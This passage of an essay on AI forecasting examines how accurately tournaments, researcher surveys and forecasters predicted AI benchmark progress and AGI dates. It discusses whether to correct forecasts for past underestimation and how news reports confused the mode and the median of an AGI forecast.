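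Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The comparison is therefore less damaging to the AI forecasts than it sounds, but it is still a reason to check any forecast of a test score against the trend.

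The tournament's organizers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose long-run forecasts deserve trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. This doesn't directly show whether accurate participants gave earlier AGI dates, because the published comparison concerns risks by 2100. It also uses accuracy on all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. A better test would use accuracy on AI questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organizers say they look forward to identifying the newer panel's most accurate forecasters on those questions and seeing what they believe about other topics.

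For now, the scores give some reason to think the tournament's AGI dates, 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, are too late. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly over three years than it did, and anyone who extrapolated from that slower pace would have put AGI too far away. But a person can expect rapid progress on tests and still give a late date because they think test results are weak evidence about real work. The experts gave higher probabilities to what happened and also had the earlier AGI date, which is slight evidence for that date. However, Hadshar lists only nine domain experts who answered the AGI question, and an error in forecasting MATH scores can't be converted into a number of years.

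A more direct check will come in 2030, when the tournament question on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists is due to resolve. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" will favor the experts by nine to one, while a "no" will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought a "no" very likely.

### Forecasts that were out of date when made

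Respondents to the 2022 survey of AI researchers missed milestones that AI had already reached. AI Impacts had kept every task from its 2016 survey, including those AI had since mastered. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates from both surveys with judgments of when AI first met each milestone.

| Milestone | Reached | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
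| Group previously unseen objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
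| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI had reached the first three milestones before the survey opened. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series champion, yet three years later the median researcher didn't expect AI to reach the poker milestone until 2027. Some of these judgments are disputable. For example, 80,000 Hours gives a later survey date for the Python milestone and thinks AI reached it later too. But the poker forecast was wrong under any plausible grading.

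Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, so they read the question as harder than it was. Alexander tested this explanation with the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for these were still between four and ten years, even though they weren't trick questions. The error is larger under the survey's definition, because Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could choose to do it within a year. The right answer for all five was therefore already zero years.

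Some of the survey's answers were already three years behind the published research when it closed. No cutoff would have caught this, because both event-based and calendar-based rules treat the survey as current on its closing day. An organizer can look for the problem by including a few questions that published results have already settled. Wrong answers wouldn't prove that a respondent's AGI date was bad, since a robotics expert may never have read about poker, but they would show how much recent research the group had missed.

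Forecasters sometimes lack information because it doesn't exist yet. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), researchers asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent said after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models had already passed that level. OpenAI's o3 was one of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The respondents couldn't have looked up that result, so their error is weaker evidence of how closely they followed the field.

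### Correcting for past underestimation

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in a 2021 contest run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, and that forecasters did so again in the follow-up for 2023. The tournament participants also underestimated progress, and the 2022 researchers predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones in the table. An analyst could measure how much past forecasts overestimated the wait and shorten the waits in current forecasts in proportion.

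Forecasters learn from their own errors, so an analyst who adjusts their later forecasts for those errors can count the same evidence twice. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes a history of Eli Lifland's AGI dates. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060. In July 2022, after noting that both he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", he moved it to about 2050. That cut the expected wait from about 39 years to 28, or by nearly 30%. An analyst who took off another 30% for the same misses would get about 2042. Lifland's median did reach 2038 by January 2024, but by then there was new evidence, including GPT-4.

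Forecasts made in late 2024 show what a routine correction might have done. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the values several measures would have at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
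| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Raising every test-score forecast because earlier forecasters had guessed too low would have helped on Cybench and OSWorld, but it would have made two nearly perfect forecasts worse and increased the error on SWE-bench. One group's past error also needn't apply to another group, and the survey's respondents were not the people who took part in the tournament. The AI Digest, which released the survey, recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Ajeya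 Cotra, who finished third, reviewed her own forecasts and found them too high on almost every test and far too low on revenue, the reverse of what she considered the conventional wisdom.

Old data explains some of the revenue error, but not most of it. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

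Forecasters with short timelines can also expect progress to be faster than it is. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's 2025 scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 1.75 and 2.75 years after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

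The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The median across individual predictions is 84%, but nearly half of them concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. One of its comparisons also depends on which old forecast is treated as the original. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. A record has to keep both the mistaken graph and the corrected one so that people can tell which forecast readers saw.

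The direction of error has also changed over time. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 researchers' milestone forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and what happened, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if all their predicted waits had been 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times shorter. Someone who calibrated on that survey would therefore have left the 2022 dates unchanged, even though they were much too late.

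Alexander suggests that the difference may have arisen because respondents partly chose a wait that sounded reasonable whatever the year. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If a task seems "about six years" away, people will say so in both 2016 and 2022, but if it is achieved in 2022, only the 2016 answer can be right.

A correction based on the forecasting record in 2021 would have moved forecasts in the wrong direction. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would, but only 11 did. Dillon considered this only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, partly because progress on one question makes progress on others more likely. An analyst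 who corrected for it in the summer of 2021 would have pushed predicted dates back, just as Steinhardt's forecasters were about to underestimate progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

Forecasting errors also depend on the kind of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias in 69 resolved questions, but forecasters had expected too little progress on tests and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. The tournament's climate forecasts also show that people don't always underestimate technology. Even in biology, a surprising test score doesn't necessarily mean a surprising practical effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after a trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work, most forecasters slightly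 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

It isn't obvious which of these an AGI date resembles. Metaculus's weak AGI question is a list of tests, so past errors in forecasting test results seem most relevant to it, but its median after GPT-4 turned out to be too early. HLMI depends on what machines could do across the whole economy, and there is no comparable record for that.

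Alexander objects to all improvised corrections, because people with short timelines and people with long ones each assume that the other side is biased, and many forecasters have already tried to allow for their own biases. This is a good argument against shifting a date on the grounds that experts "always" underestimate AI. It is weaker against a correction that an analyst has measured on similar questions from the same group and applies only to forecasts made before the group could see its errors. Hardly any current AGI forecast meets those conditions, so for most of them it is better to widen the range of dates than to move the middle.

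### Reporting an old forecast

People can misread even a well-kept record if they compare the wrong numbers. The AI Futures Project made this complaint about several news articles from around January 2026 in its account of how its forecasts had changed. *AI 2027* had described events in 2027 because that was its authors' modal year, the one they thought most likely. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared that year with a newer model's output for median inputs, and the *Washington Post* also compared it with Daniel Kokotajlo's new median.

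The mode and median of a single forecast can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030 because the probabilities don't add up to 50% until then. A reporter who quotes the mode in April and the median in January will describe a three-year delay even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

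Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by less than the articles implied. His median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a change of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from his earlier mode, the single most likely year, instead of his median makes the delay look a year longer. Four of the articles also treated the default result on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. A single model run with every input at its median can also give a different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. Neither date includes the forecasters' adjustments for what the model leaves out.

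The group accepted some responsibility, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and published a history of both forecasters' medians. That history includes some guesses. The group inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 from a 30% chance by 2040, and it based his November 2020 entry on a forecast about a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Anyone who reuses the series should say which points were converted from other forecasts.

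The same mistake is easy to make with surveys. In 2023, the researchers who named years for HLMI gave a wait of 17 years. The 2022 figure of 37 years combined both ways of asking, so comparing the two suggests that the wait fell by 20 years, when the like-for-like fall was 13.

A fair report of a forecast therefore needs more than a year. "Experts expect AGI by 2060" is nearly useless. A better version would say that in summer 2022, machine learning researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption. The writer should add that the year was 2164 when researchers in the same survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks.
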